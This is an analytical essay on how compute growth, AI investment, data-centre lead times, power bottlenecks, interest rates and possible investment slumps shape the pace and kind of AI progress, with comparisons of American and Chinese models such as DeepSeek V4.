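Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the most direct evidence that larger training runs are not the main source of progress. He wrote in December that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

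If the largest training runs had kept growing 3.6-fold a year after 2023, they would have reached about 10²⁷ operations by 2026, more than ten times what most of these Claude models used. Kaplan adds that public estimates of the models' training compute have typically been too high. Anyone who relied on them would have attributed too much of the models' capability to compute and too little to methods.

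Yet Anthropic now spends nearly $40 billion a year on compute. Even at 2023 prices, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $250 million, less than 1% of that. Part of the rest goes to serving customers, and another large part goes to research. Whitfill and colleagues assume, based on an Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI, that final training runs use only about a tenth of research compute. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His account weakens the case that money buys capability through ever larger models, but money could still buy it through experiments.

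OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss is its prediction error at the end of that stage. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds.

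METR researchers Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of pretraining loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, the decline should have slowed. Better methods could explain the faster decline, especially if AI was helping to find them.

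A delayed increase in compute could also explain the jump. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary research at once, using computing power that had built up in the meantime. If so, much of the jump reflects earlier spending, and the trend after February should not continue for long. The data can't yet show whether this is right, because the faster period is less than a year old.

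Pretraining loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning. Conversely, METR noted in December that broad capability measures show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

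### Whether AI or compute sped up the research

If AI systems can do the work of researchers, ideas might become plentiful without a larger budget. METR studied this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

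Both numbers are uncertain. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyses the tests, and including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4-fold. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) quote the attribution as "perhaps ≈80%" and calculate that AI alone would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

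Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of overall progress would require four to nine times as much research labour. Methods are only one part of effective compute, so if training compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps two and a half to three times. Labour is also only one input into finding methods. If it matters about as much as experiment compute, it must rise by the square of the speed-up. The range allows for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.

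Cotra guesses that the current figure is nearer ten, because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. That would be like giving each researcher ten working days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

Other evidence points to a substantial effect but doesn't establish one that large. In METR's *Notes*, Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that contributors now merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. Under standard economic assumptions, he finds that coding agents alone would make researchers more than twice as productive.

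Karthik Tadepalli objects that this reasoning leaves out how a company would respond to more productive researchers. If AI helps a team produce ten times as many ideas but it has no more chips, most of the ideas will wait in a queue. The company therefore has a strong reason to expand research compute in proportion to AI's help. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, represents this with a formula he takes from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research:

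software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A company needs 3.5 times as much labour (including work done by AI) to double the pace of software progress if its research compute stays fixed. If it increases both together, it needs only twice as much of each, and compute accounts for 45% of the speedup. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to the extra research compute, so Tadepalli concludes that AI's own share is below half.

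METR's finding on compute does not contradict him. Its researchers are confident that faster growth in *training* compute does not explain the acceleration, but a company can give many more chips to experiments without making its training runs grow any faster. This would also fit Kaplan's description of research as needing far more compute than training the models does.

Tadepalli infers the increase in research compute from Anthropic's incentives. Anthropic's rising total bill suggests that it could afford more experiments, but doesn't show that its research compute grew faster than before, as an acceleration would require. Chips are also scarce, and chips used for research can't serve paying customers. If Anthropic raised research compute by only the square root of the increase in labour, AI would account for about 57% of the acceleration under the same formula.

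Part of the disagreement is about how to assign credit. If AI's help led Anthropic to buy more chips for research, it is fair to call AI the cause of the whole speed-up. But wealth still mattered, because the speed-up would have been smaller if Anthropic couldn't have paid for the chips.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling from more labour rules out the view that progress is impossible without more compute, though compute could still slow progress later. But if research compute rose along with labour, the doubling is much weaker evidence that labour alone is enough. METR expects no obvious bottleneck over the next year, but that may only be because Anthropic can keep buying chips.

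The blogger nostalgebraist, in a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that either AI labour or research compute is the main explanation for the speed-up. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have made the same gains from reinforcement learning a year later. That would help explain why the estimated speed-up falls to 1.4-fold when other companies' models are included. It would also leave less of the acceleration to attribute to AI labour and compute.

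The 44% and 57% therefore illustrate the argument rather than measure AI's real share. AI is probably helping Anthropic's researchers a good deal, but it is not known how much of that help would remain with a smaller computing budget. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated in September that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger. If so, continued acceleration would still depend on inputs that someone has to pay for.

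### A world with half the compute growth

The table shows how long, under each view, it would take to make four years' worth of progress at full compute growth if compute grew half as fast in logarithmic terms.

| What makes methods improve | Loss of pace | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute alone, as in the model from Whitfill and colleagues | 50% | 8 years |
| Experiment compute and human staff, with hiring unchanged | 45% | 7.3 years |
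| Experiment compute and AI labour that grows tenfold a year regardless of compute | 30% | 5.7 years |
| Ideas that arrive regardless of budget, using figures from Ho and colleagues | 23% | 5.2 years |

The AI labour row is a rough calculation that combines Tadepalli's formula with the model from Whitfill and colleagues. It assumes that training and experiment compute would otherwise grow 3.6-fold a year. It probably understates the loss, because a company with fewer chips can also run fewer AI researchers. If the growth of AI labour also halved, the loss would return to about 50%.

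The last row uses Ho and colleagues' estimate that methods contribute 0.3 units of progress a year, and halves only the remaining progress. Across their range for the contribution of methods, the loss runs from about 5% to about 40%. This calculation also assumes that new ideas cost nothing, which seems unlikely, since AI companies probably wouldn't devote so much compute to experiments if they could get the results without them. But a company might pay heavily to find an idea six months before its rivals. The experiments could then be worth their cost to each company while doing less to speed up the field as a whole.

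A sudden cut in research compute could have a smaller effect than the upper rows of the table suggest. Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that limiting capabilities research to 15% of AI companies' compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a company initially spends 64% of its compute on this research. When AI research is already moving very fast, even a deep cut may cause only a short delay.

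Being richer gives a world a larger lead in capability if money also buys better methods. In the earlier calculation, a six-month lead in compute became a lead of about three months in capability, assuming the poorer world gets better methods regardless of its spending. If methods come from experiments that need compute, the poorer world also has to wait for those methods, and it stays six months behind in capability. This comparison is between whole worlds, since a poor country can often copy methods that a rich one has paid to discover.

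Slower economic growth alone could hardly halve compute growth, but compute growth could fall by more than half if the investment share stopped rising. With the earlier figures for chip prices and 2% annual growth in output, compute purchases would then grow about a third as fast as they have recently, in logarithmic terms. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, time horizons would double every 20 months instead of every seven, or every 19 months if output grew 4% a year.

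## Delays, credit and crashes between wealth and computing power

The calculations so far include no delay between spending money and having working chips. In practice, a company that wants a lot of computing power may wait years for someone to build the data centre, the power supply and perhaps the chip factory. It also has to raise much of the money from lenders and shareholders, who can change their minds halfway through. A rich economy can therefore have much less computing power than it could afford, and a short slump in AI investment can hold back computing budgets more than many years of slow growth.

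### How long compute takes to build

The lead time is the delay between deciding to invest in computing power and being able to use it. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated lead times for projects of different sizes.

| What the developer has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | About $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
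| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | About $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | About $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Renting a thousand chips for a month is quick because the cloud company has already paid for the chips and the building that houses them. Developers who want tens of thousands of chips usually buy their own and wait for delivery, and those who want hundreds of thousands often need a new data centre. Existing factories could not make enough chips for a $300 billion investment, which might require tens or hundreds of millions of Nvidia's H100 chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, made one to two million H100s in 2024.

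From the top of the table to the bottom, investment rises tenfold four times and the delay grows by four to five years, so Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase adds about a year. Projects vary widely around this average. Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days, while Meta's planned Hyperion site has a lead time of four to five years. Epoch AI also thinks a delay of only four months per tenfold increase is plausible.

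A long lead time does not by itself slow growth. If every order took five years to arrive but companies ordered more each year, deliveries would grow as fast as the orders had, only five years later. Growth slows if lead times get longer as projects get bigger. It slows further if investors want to see the results of one expansion before they pay for the next. Epoch AI expects them to do this, because a thousandfold expansion would be an extremely expensive mistake if the returns disappointed. They are more likely to expand tenfold, see how much revenue the new models bring in, and then decide whether to expand again.

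Epoch AI applied this reasoning to OpenAI, which probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, the projected date slips to around 2035, which implies growth of only about 1.5-fold a year.

Much of this five-year slip depends on how the delays add up. A trillion dollars is 67 times $15 billion, or slightly less than two tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase added one year, the cluster would arrive around 2032. Epoch AI gets a later date because it assumes the delays accumulate as the company grows. That assumption makes sense if investors wait for results at each stage, but much less if they commit to the next stage while the previous one is still under construction.

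### What held up building in 2026

So far, investors have not waited. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) find that combined capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose by 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025. Company forecasts imply a rise of 98% in 2026, to about $755 billion. Construction has also been fast. The International Energy Agency, which tracks large AI data centres by satellite, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that their capacity more than tripled in 18 months, which is slightly more than a doubling each year.

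These figures are evidence against an early slowdown, but they do not refute Epoch AI's argument. Companies pay for land, buildings and equipment before the chips start running, so spending can keep accelerating for a while after construction delays begin. Individual developers can also increase their computing power faster than the world total grows by renting what others have built. Anthropic's compute bill grew almost a hundredfold between 2023 and late 2026, which would have been much harder if it had built every data centre itself.

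Electricity is now one of the main obstacles. The IEA's annual outlook, published in November 2026, projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, up from 485 in 2025 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 gigawatts (GW), roughly Britain's peak demand, according to a Chinese financial news report on the outlook (东方财富网, 2026, *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负*). In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would need more power than the market's entire current peak demand. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) puts the expected spending at $4 trillion and describes power production and distribution as barely keeping up.

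Slides from the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) list six bottlenecks on a scale of two to six years: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, computer memory and advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory. A newsletter summary, *The IEA Weighs in*, gives waits of two to three years for transformers, five years for gas turbines and one to two years for high-end memory. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

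Some of these waits are longer than Epoch AI assumed. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, and Epoch AI assumed two to three because demand from AI companies might clear some of the obstacles. Instead, strong demand seems to have lengthened the queue. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and the turbine alone now takes about five years to arrive. Manufacturers have been cautious about building new factories, presumably because they don't want idle factories if the boom ends.

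Developers have tried to avoid the queue for the grid by generating their own power. They have proposed 70 GW of generation at data centres, but only 5.6 GW is under construction. A site that depends on its own gas turbines needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and swings in load, and it still has to wait for the turbines. Projects with a total capacity of more than 2,500 GW are waiting for grid connections worldwide, according to *IEA 2026 electricity report*, a summary by the International Institute of Refrigeration. These include wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, and they all compete for the same engineers and equipment.

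Developers also need permission to build. The IEA finds that applications for data centres are straining planning systems, and that communities increasingly oppose projects because of electricity prices and environmental damage. A richer company can offer residents more compensation, but residents may care less about the money if they are richer too.

The IEA's main projection has electricity use by AI data centres tripling between 2025 and 2030, which is about 25% a year, compared with 50% in 2025. If computing power would otherwise triple each year and chips keep becoming more energy-efficient at their current pace, the slower growth in electricity use would cut growth in computing power from threefold to about 2.5-fold a year. That would be a noticeable slowdown, but computing power would still grow quickly because most of its growth comes from better chips.

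Past economic growth may help AI through the industrial capacity it leaves behind, even where extra money today would achieve little. An economy that has grown steadily for decades has usually built more power stations, transmission lines and factories. When turbines are scarce, a country that suddenly becomes richer, or suddenly wants more AI, can bid up their price but cannot get many more of them for several years.

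### Why investors pay before the profits arrive

Data centres now cost more than technology companies can pay from their own funds. The IEA concludes that the pace of building now depends on capital markets, and therefore on what investors expect AI to earn. A poor country with confident foreign investors could build more data centres than a rich one whose investors had lost interest.

An AI company's commitments can run far ahead of its income, as Anthropic's do. Wachter and Wachter estimate that Amazon will invest $285 billion in 2027, partly because OpenAI has committed to use 2 GW of Amazon's Trainium chips and Anthropic has committed to use 5 GW. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the cost of AI capacity at $10 billion to $15 billion per GW, so 5 GW would cost $50 billion to $75 billion. Anthropic's entire compute bill is now close to $40 billion a year. Amazon has good reason to build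 this much only if it expects its customers to keep growing very quickly.

Microsoft has made similar commitments. Its agreed leases that had not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, and some do not start until 2031. Such contracts keep construction going for a while if confidence falls, but they can leave a company paying for capacity it no longer needs.

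Investors do not fund every plan, however. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. The five companies in Wachter and Wachter's data may together invest around $1.1 trillion in 2027. That is far more than in 2024 but far below $25 trillion, the optimal AI investment for 2025 in the GATE model.

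### What the spending implies about expected growth

Wachter and Wachter work backwards from this spending to the beliefs that would justify it. Their model has an AI sector and a non-AI sector. In the AI sector, productivity occasionally jumps, which they call a boom. The amount of capital worth owning rises in proportion to productivity, so companies invest heavily to reach the new level. Afterwards, they only have to replace equipment as it wears out.

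The size of the boom comes from a short calculation:

1. The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022. If a quarter of AI capital wears out each year and this spending only replaced it, the sector's capital was worth 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion.
2. The companies invest $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027, including forecasts. This is about 3.95 times the original capital.
3. That spending must replace the old equipment for one year, expand the capital by a factor $m$, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of three more years. So $3.95 = 0.25 + (m - 1) + 0.75m$.
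4. Solving for $m$ gives about 2.7. Productivity in the AI sector must therefore have risen 2.7-fold for the companies to break even.

Because the AI sector started at only about 3% of output, a 2.7-fold boom adds about 5% to US GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter call this the moderate scenario. They then allow for another boom of the same size in 2029 and another in 2030, each with a 50% chance. This gives a 25% chance of no further boom, a 50% chance of one, which would raise the total gain to 20%, and a 25% chance of two, which would raise it to 58%.

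Only the 2.7-fold boom comes from investment data. The 50% probabilities are assumed, to represent maximum uncertainty, so the spending is not evidence that investors expect 20% or 58%. The 2.7-fold figure itself depends on an estimate of $1,090 billion in spending for 2027, a year for which no company has given formal guidance. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026, the same formula would give a boom of about 2.4-fold.

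The companies could also be wrong. Wachter and Wachter mention that managers may be caught up in a bubble, or that each company may be investing as though it will win most of the market. To allow for the second possibility, they repeat the calculation for each company, and the required boom ranges from twofold for Amazon to sixfold for Oracle. Still, their result implies that the companies need AI to be very profitable to justify what they are building, but don't need a takeoff.

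### Whether expecting a takeoff makes borrowing dearer

The optimism that brings money into AI could also make borrowing more expensive. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would rise sharply if people expected transformative AI soon. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, and people who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Less saving and more borrowing would push rates up.

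The simplest version of the argument uses a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

$r = \rho + g/\sigma$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate, $\rho$ is people's impatience, which includes the risk of dying, $g$ is the growth rate of consumption, and $\sigma$ measures how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another. With $\rho$ at 1% and $\sigma$ at 1, the interest rate is 2% when growth is 1%, and 31% when growth is 30%, the rate Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI that goes well.

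Data on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada support the link between real interest rates and growth. Higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Long-run forecasts covering 89 countries also show that real rates are higher where forecasters expect more growth. This is reasonable evidence for growth within the normal range, but bond investors in these countries never expected 30% growth, so any estimate of the effect at that level relies on theory.

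Chow and colleagues also describe cases where the argument fails. If people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, they have no reason to save less when a boom lifts everyone equally. The same is true if AI creates new goods so attractive that extra money stays just as valuable to people as they get richer. Interest rates would also not rise if neither consumers nor investors expected the change. The risk of extinction would still raise rates in the first two cases.

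Uncertainty is probably a more important objection, because hardly anyone is sure what AI will do. If growth next year is certain to be 1%, the same values of $\rho$ and $\sigma$ give an interest rate of 2%. Adding a 10% chance of 30% growth raises the rate to about 4.3%. Adding a 10% chance that AI makes people 20% poorer as well lowers it to about 1.6%, which is below the original 2% even though expected growth has risen from 1% to 1.8%. People save more to protect themselves against the bad outcome, and this outweighs the effect of the good one.

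Wachter and Wachter's estimates are correspondingly small. In the long run, when AI makes up almost the whole economy and each year has a 4% chance of a boom, the risk-free interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by about three points. Both effects are smaller while AI is still a small part of the economy. In May 2026, 30-year inflation-linked US government bonds yielded 2.7%. That yield is hard to reconcile with a widespread and confident belief that a growth explosion is imminent, but investors could still think one is possible.

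In Wachter and Wachter's model, more expensive borrowing reduces demand for AI equipment much less than demand for other capital. Owning capital for a year costs the return that investors require plus the loss from wear. For AI equipment, this is 15% + 25% = 40% of its price. If the required return rises by 3.5 percentage points, the total cost rises by less than a tenth, and companies want about 12% less AI capital. Other capital wears out at 7% a year and needs a return of only 5%, so the same increase cuts the desired amount by about a third.

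Chips are less sensitive to interest rates than most investments because their owners replace them often. Power stations and transmission lines last much longer, so they probably respond more like other capital. High interest rates could therefore do the most damage to the parts of the supply chain that already take the longest to build.

Even if required returns rose by 29 percentage points, as in Chow and colleagues' example of 30% growth, the desired amount of AI capital would fall by only slightly more than half. A 2.7-fold rise in AI productivity would outweigh that fall. Investors who expected a takeoff would probably move money from housing and factories to AI, as long as they thought they would keep the profits.

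Ordinary growth has the same side effect on a smaller scale. By the Ramsey rule, the real interest rate is two percentage points higher when people expect the economy to grow at 3% instead of 1%. The higher rate reduces the desired amount of AI capital by about 7%, but twenty years of growth at 3% make the economy 48% larger than growth at 1% would.

### What a two-year slump would do

A loss of confidence could matter more than interest rates. Suppose AI investment falls by half, stays there for two years, returns to its old level in the third year, and then grows as fast as it did before. Suppose also that computing power was growing 2.5-fold a year before the slump, chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, and existing chips keep working. In the table, the stock of computing power at the start of the slump is 100.

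| Time since the slump began | Compute without the slump | Compute with the slump | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 250 | 145 | 7 months |
| 2 years | 625 | 211 | 14 months |
| 3 years | 1,563 | 410 | 18 months |
| 5 years | 9,766 | 2,147 | 20 months |

Computing power more than doubles even during the slump, because half the old budget still buys a lot of chips and each year's chips are better than the last. The delay keeps growing for a while after the slump ends because spending restarts from its old level instead of the higher level it would have reached.

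Capability falls less far behind if methods keep improving regardless of spending. If those improvements give a threefold gain each year, AI ends up about nine months behind where it would have been. If methods improve only through experiments that need compute, as in the model from Whitfill and colleagues, the delay approaches the full 20 months. A single bad investment slump could therefore matter more than two decades of slow growth. With compute growing at the same pace, an economy that grew at 4% instead of 1% for twenty years gained a lead of only about eight months.

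In a real slump, companies would not start new data centres, would cancel options on land and power, and would put off expanding chip factories. They would keep running most of the chips they own, because they have already paid for them and a chip only has to earn more than its electricity and upkeep to be worth running. They would also usually finish construction that was almost complete. Some of the effect on compute would therefore come a year or two after spending fell.

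Developers could also protect their largest training runs by taking chips away from experiments or from serving paying customers. In 2025, Epoch AI thought that leading companies could increase training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their chips, even if their total compute grew more slowly. But a company whose investors had lost patience might prefer to keep using its chips to serve customers.

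Researchers could also lose their jobs in a crash. Businesses have usually cut research spending in recessions, even though their engineers have fewer orders to work on then. AI developers that rely on outside money to cover their losses would have less choice about making cuts than profitable companies such as Google. But researchers who lost their jobs could take their ideas to the profitable companies, so the field as a whole might lose less than the failed companies did.

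The simple calculation probably overstates the delay if power is the main constraint when the slump begins. Some of the chips that companies stop buying would have sat in warehouses, and the queues for turbines and grid connections would get shorter. The calculation could understate the delay if suppliers cancelled new factories or chip companies cut their research. If chips stopped improving during the slump, after two years compute would be 18 months behind instead of 14.

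Experts' estimates of the effect vary with how much they think research depends on compute. Epoch AI believes slower growth in compute would be "a big deal", since researchers would run fewer or smaller experiments. Larsen and Dean estimate a one-year delay from a deliberate limit on capabilities research rather than a crash, but the size of the cut is similar. The limit leaves researchers with slightly less than a quarter of their compute, and after three years the slump leaves the world with slightly more than a quarter of the compute it would have had. Their estimate also falls between the nine and 20 months calculated above.

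Investment could fall even if AI succeeds. In Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, companies eventually own all the AI capital they want, and annual investment settles at $441 billion, about 60% below the estimate for 2027. Unlike a two-year slump, this fall is permanent. Computing power would then grow mostly through better chips, and AI progress would be slower unless a new breakthrough made it worthwhile to expand again.

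### What a crash would leave behind

The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s is a precedent. Investment peaked at about 1.5% of US GDP, compared with a forecast of 2.4% for AI in 2026. Companies laid far more optical fibre than customers wanted at the time, and many of them failed, but the fibre remained and later internet companies could use it cheaply.

Chips lose their value much faster. Wachter and Wachter assume that they last four years. If performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, a new chip bought four years later does about five times as much for the same money. After a long crash, the leftover chips would be of little use for training the best models, although academics and small companies might rent them at low prices in the meantime.

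The buildings, power stations and grid connections would last much longer than the chips. They are also among the parts that take longest to get during the current boom. After a crash, a company that bought an empty data centre with a working power supply would mostly need to order chips, which Epoch AI estimates takes about six months.

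## How plentiful or scarce computing shapes the kind of AI that is built

Developers with few chips have reason to build different kinds of AI systems, as well as less capable ones. Companies also tend to train AI systems in the skills that customers will pay for. Economic growth could therefore affect which systems exist at takeoff, even if it hardly changes when takeoff happens.

### General methods and hand-built knowledge

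AI researchers have often tried to write human knowledge into their programs. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that this helps at first but fails in the long run. From 70 years of AI research, he concludes that general methods that can use more computation are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. He names two such methods, learning and search, in which a program tries many possibilities.

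The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, which dismayed the many researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, programs that relied on search and learned by playing against themselves did better at Go than programs built on human understanding of it. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract.

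Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, while most researchers plan as though it will not. If the amount of computation were fixed, human knowledge would be one of the few ways left to improve a program. But built-in knowledge complicates a program, which can make it harder to improve with more computation later.

The size of this effect depends on how fast computing improves during a research project. If performance per dollar rises 49% a year, the same money buys 3.3 times as much computing after three years. At 6% a year, it buys only 1.2 times as much, and a team that spent those years writing down what experts know might well have the better program.

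The argument depends more on the growth of computing power than on its level. A poor world with steadily improving chips would probably reach the same general methods, only later. A world where computing stagnated might keep separate programs for medicine, translation and chess. Such programs would be less able to take over AI research. Some people think they would also be safer, because unsafe AI gains more from computing power than safe AI does.

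Sutton chose his examples in hindsight and does not count the cases in which extra computation achieved little. AI also still relies on human knowledge. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and in Patel and Han's experiment, better data saved more compute than better designs did. Cheap computing seems to have moved much of the human contribution from rules into training data.

### What Chinese developers did with fewer chips

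US export controls limit the sale of advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese developers offer some evidence of how scarce computing affects AI development. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one, while Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), puts it at roughly seven to one.

China's own chips have not closed its computing gap with the United States. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger is one of the largest in China, but Cottier and Bye (2026) find in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that it has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus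 2 in Tennessee.

The Chinese company DeepSeek economises on computing by building sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). According to *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), its V4-Pro model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, or about 3%. The model contains many small networks, known as experts, and sends each token to a few of them.

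DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so the total was about 10²⁵ operations. It would have been about 33 times as many if the model had used every parameter for every token. The true saving is smaller, because a model that used all its parameters would probably have been more capable. Sparse models also save little memory, since the chips still have to hold all the experts.

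DeepSeek saves memory by storing most of the experts' parameters in four bits each. Rounding numbers this coarsely can damage a model, so DeepSeek simulated the rounding during the later stages of training to let the model adapt. Today's chips do this arithmetic no faster than eight-bit arithmetic, though future chips could be a third more efficient at it.

The company also reduced the computation needed for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. In standard attention, the total computation grows with the square of the text's length. Some layers of V4 compress the record of earlier tokens and use only the most relevant parts, while others compress it much more heavily and use all of it. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro uses 27% as much arithmetic per token as DeepSeek's previous model and 10% as much memory for earlier tokens.

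Chip scarcity is not the only reason companies build efficient models. Google researchers developed sparse language models years before the chip controls began in 2022, and American companies also want cheaper models. DeepSeek presents its attention method, which needs less computing, mainly as a way to make long tasks practical. But according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence finds that American companies use plentiful Nvidia chips to get the best possible performance, while Chinese companies may give up some performance for efficiency.

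The kind of AI that is built also depends on which resource is scarce. China has few advanced chips but plenty of electricity, which TIME calls the AI input in which the United States is least competitive. Huawei plans to connect far more chips into a single system, which makes more sense where power is easy to get. An American developer waiting years for a gas turbine has more reason to save electricity.

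None of this led Chinese developers to go back to programming knowledge in by hand. V4 is still a large, general model that learns from data, as one would expect from Sutton's argument when a country's computing power is limited but growing.

### What a smaller model loses

DeepSeek also released a smaller model, V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. Both DeepSeek models use similar methods, so comparing them gives some idea of which capabilities suffer when computing is scarce. The scores below are for each model's longest reasoning mode.

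| Test | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 34.1% | 57.9% |
| Competition programming | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 88.4% | 89.8% |
| Tasks on a computer's command line | 56.9% | 67.9% |

The smaller model does almost as well as the larger one in mathematics and programming contests, where it can compensate for its size by reasoning for longer. It does much worse on facts, because reasoning cannot recover most facts that a model never stored. It also does worse on the harder practical tasks. A world short of computing might therefore have AI systems that solve puzzles well but know less and are less reliable at complicated work.

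The comparison with American models is less consistent. On the factual test, V4-Pro scores well below Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (75.6%) but well above Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 (both about 46%). Results clearly depend on developers' choices about data and training as well as on their computing budgets.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind in reasoning.

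The gap between American and Chinese models seemed to be closing in mid-2026. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, but beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12. By November, Wang put the American lead at six to nine months, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that it could reach nine.

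This lead is short for such a large difference in computing power. If capability depended only on training compute, and training compute grew 3.6-fold a year, a country with a ninth as much would be 21 months behind. If both countries also had the same methods, so that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, the country with less compute would be 11 months behind. The actual gap is closer to the second figure, which suggests that methods spread quickly between countries. National totals are only a rough guide to the size of training runs, though, because companies use many of their chips to serve customers.

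Chinese developers have also had more access to American computing than one would expect from the export controls. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, lists smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres just outside China, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Epoch AI found trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips through Malaysia alone.

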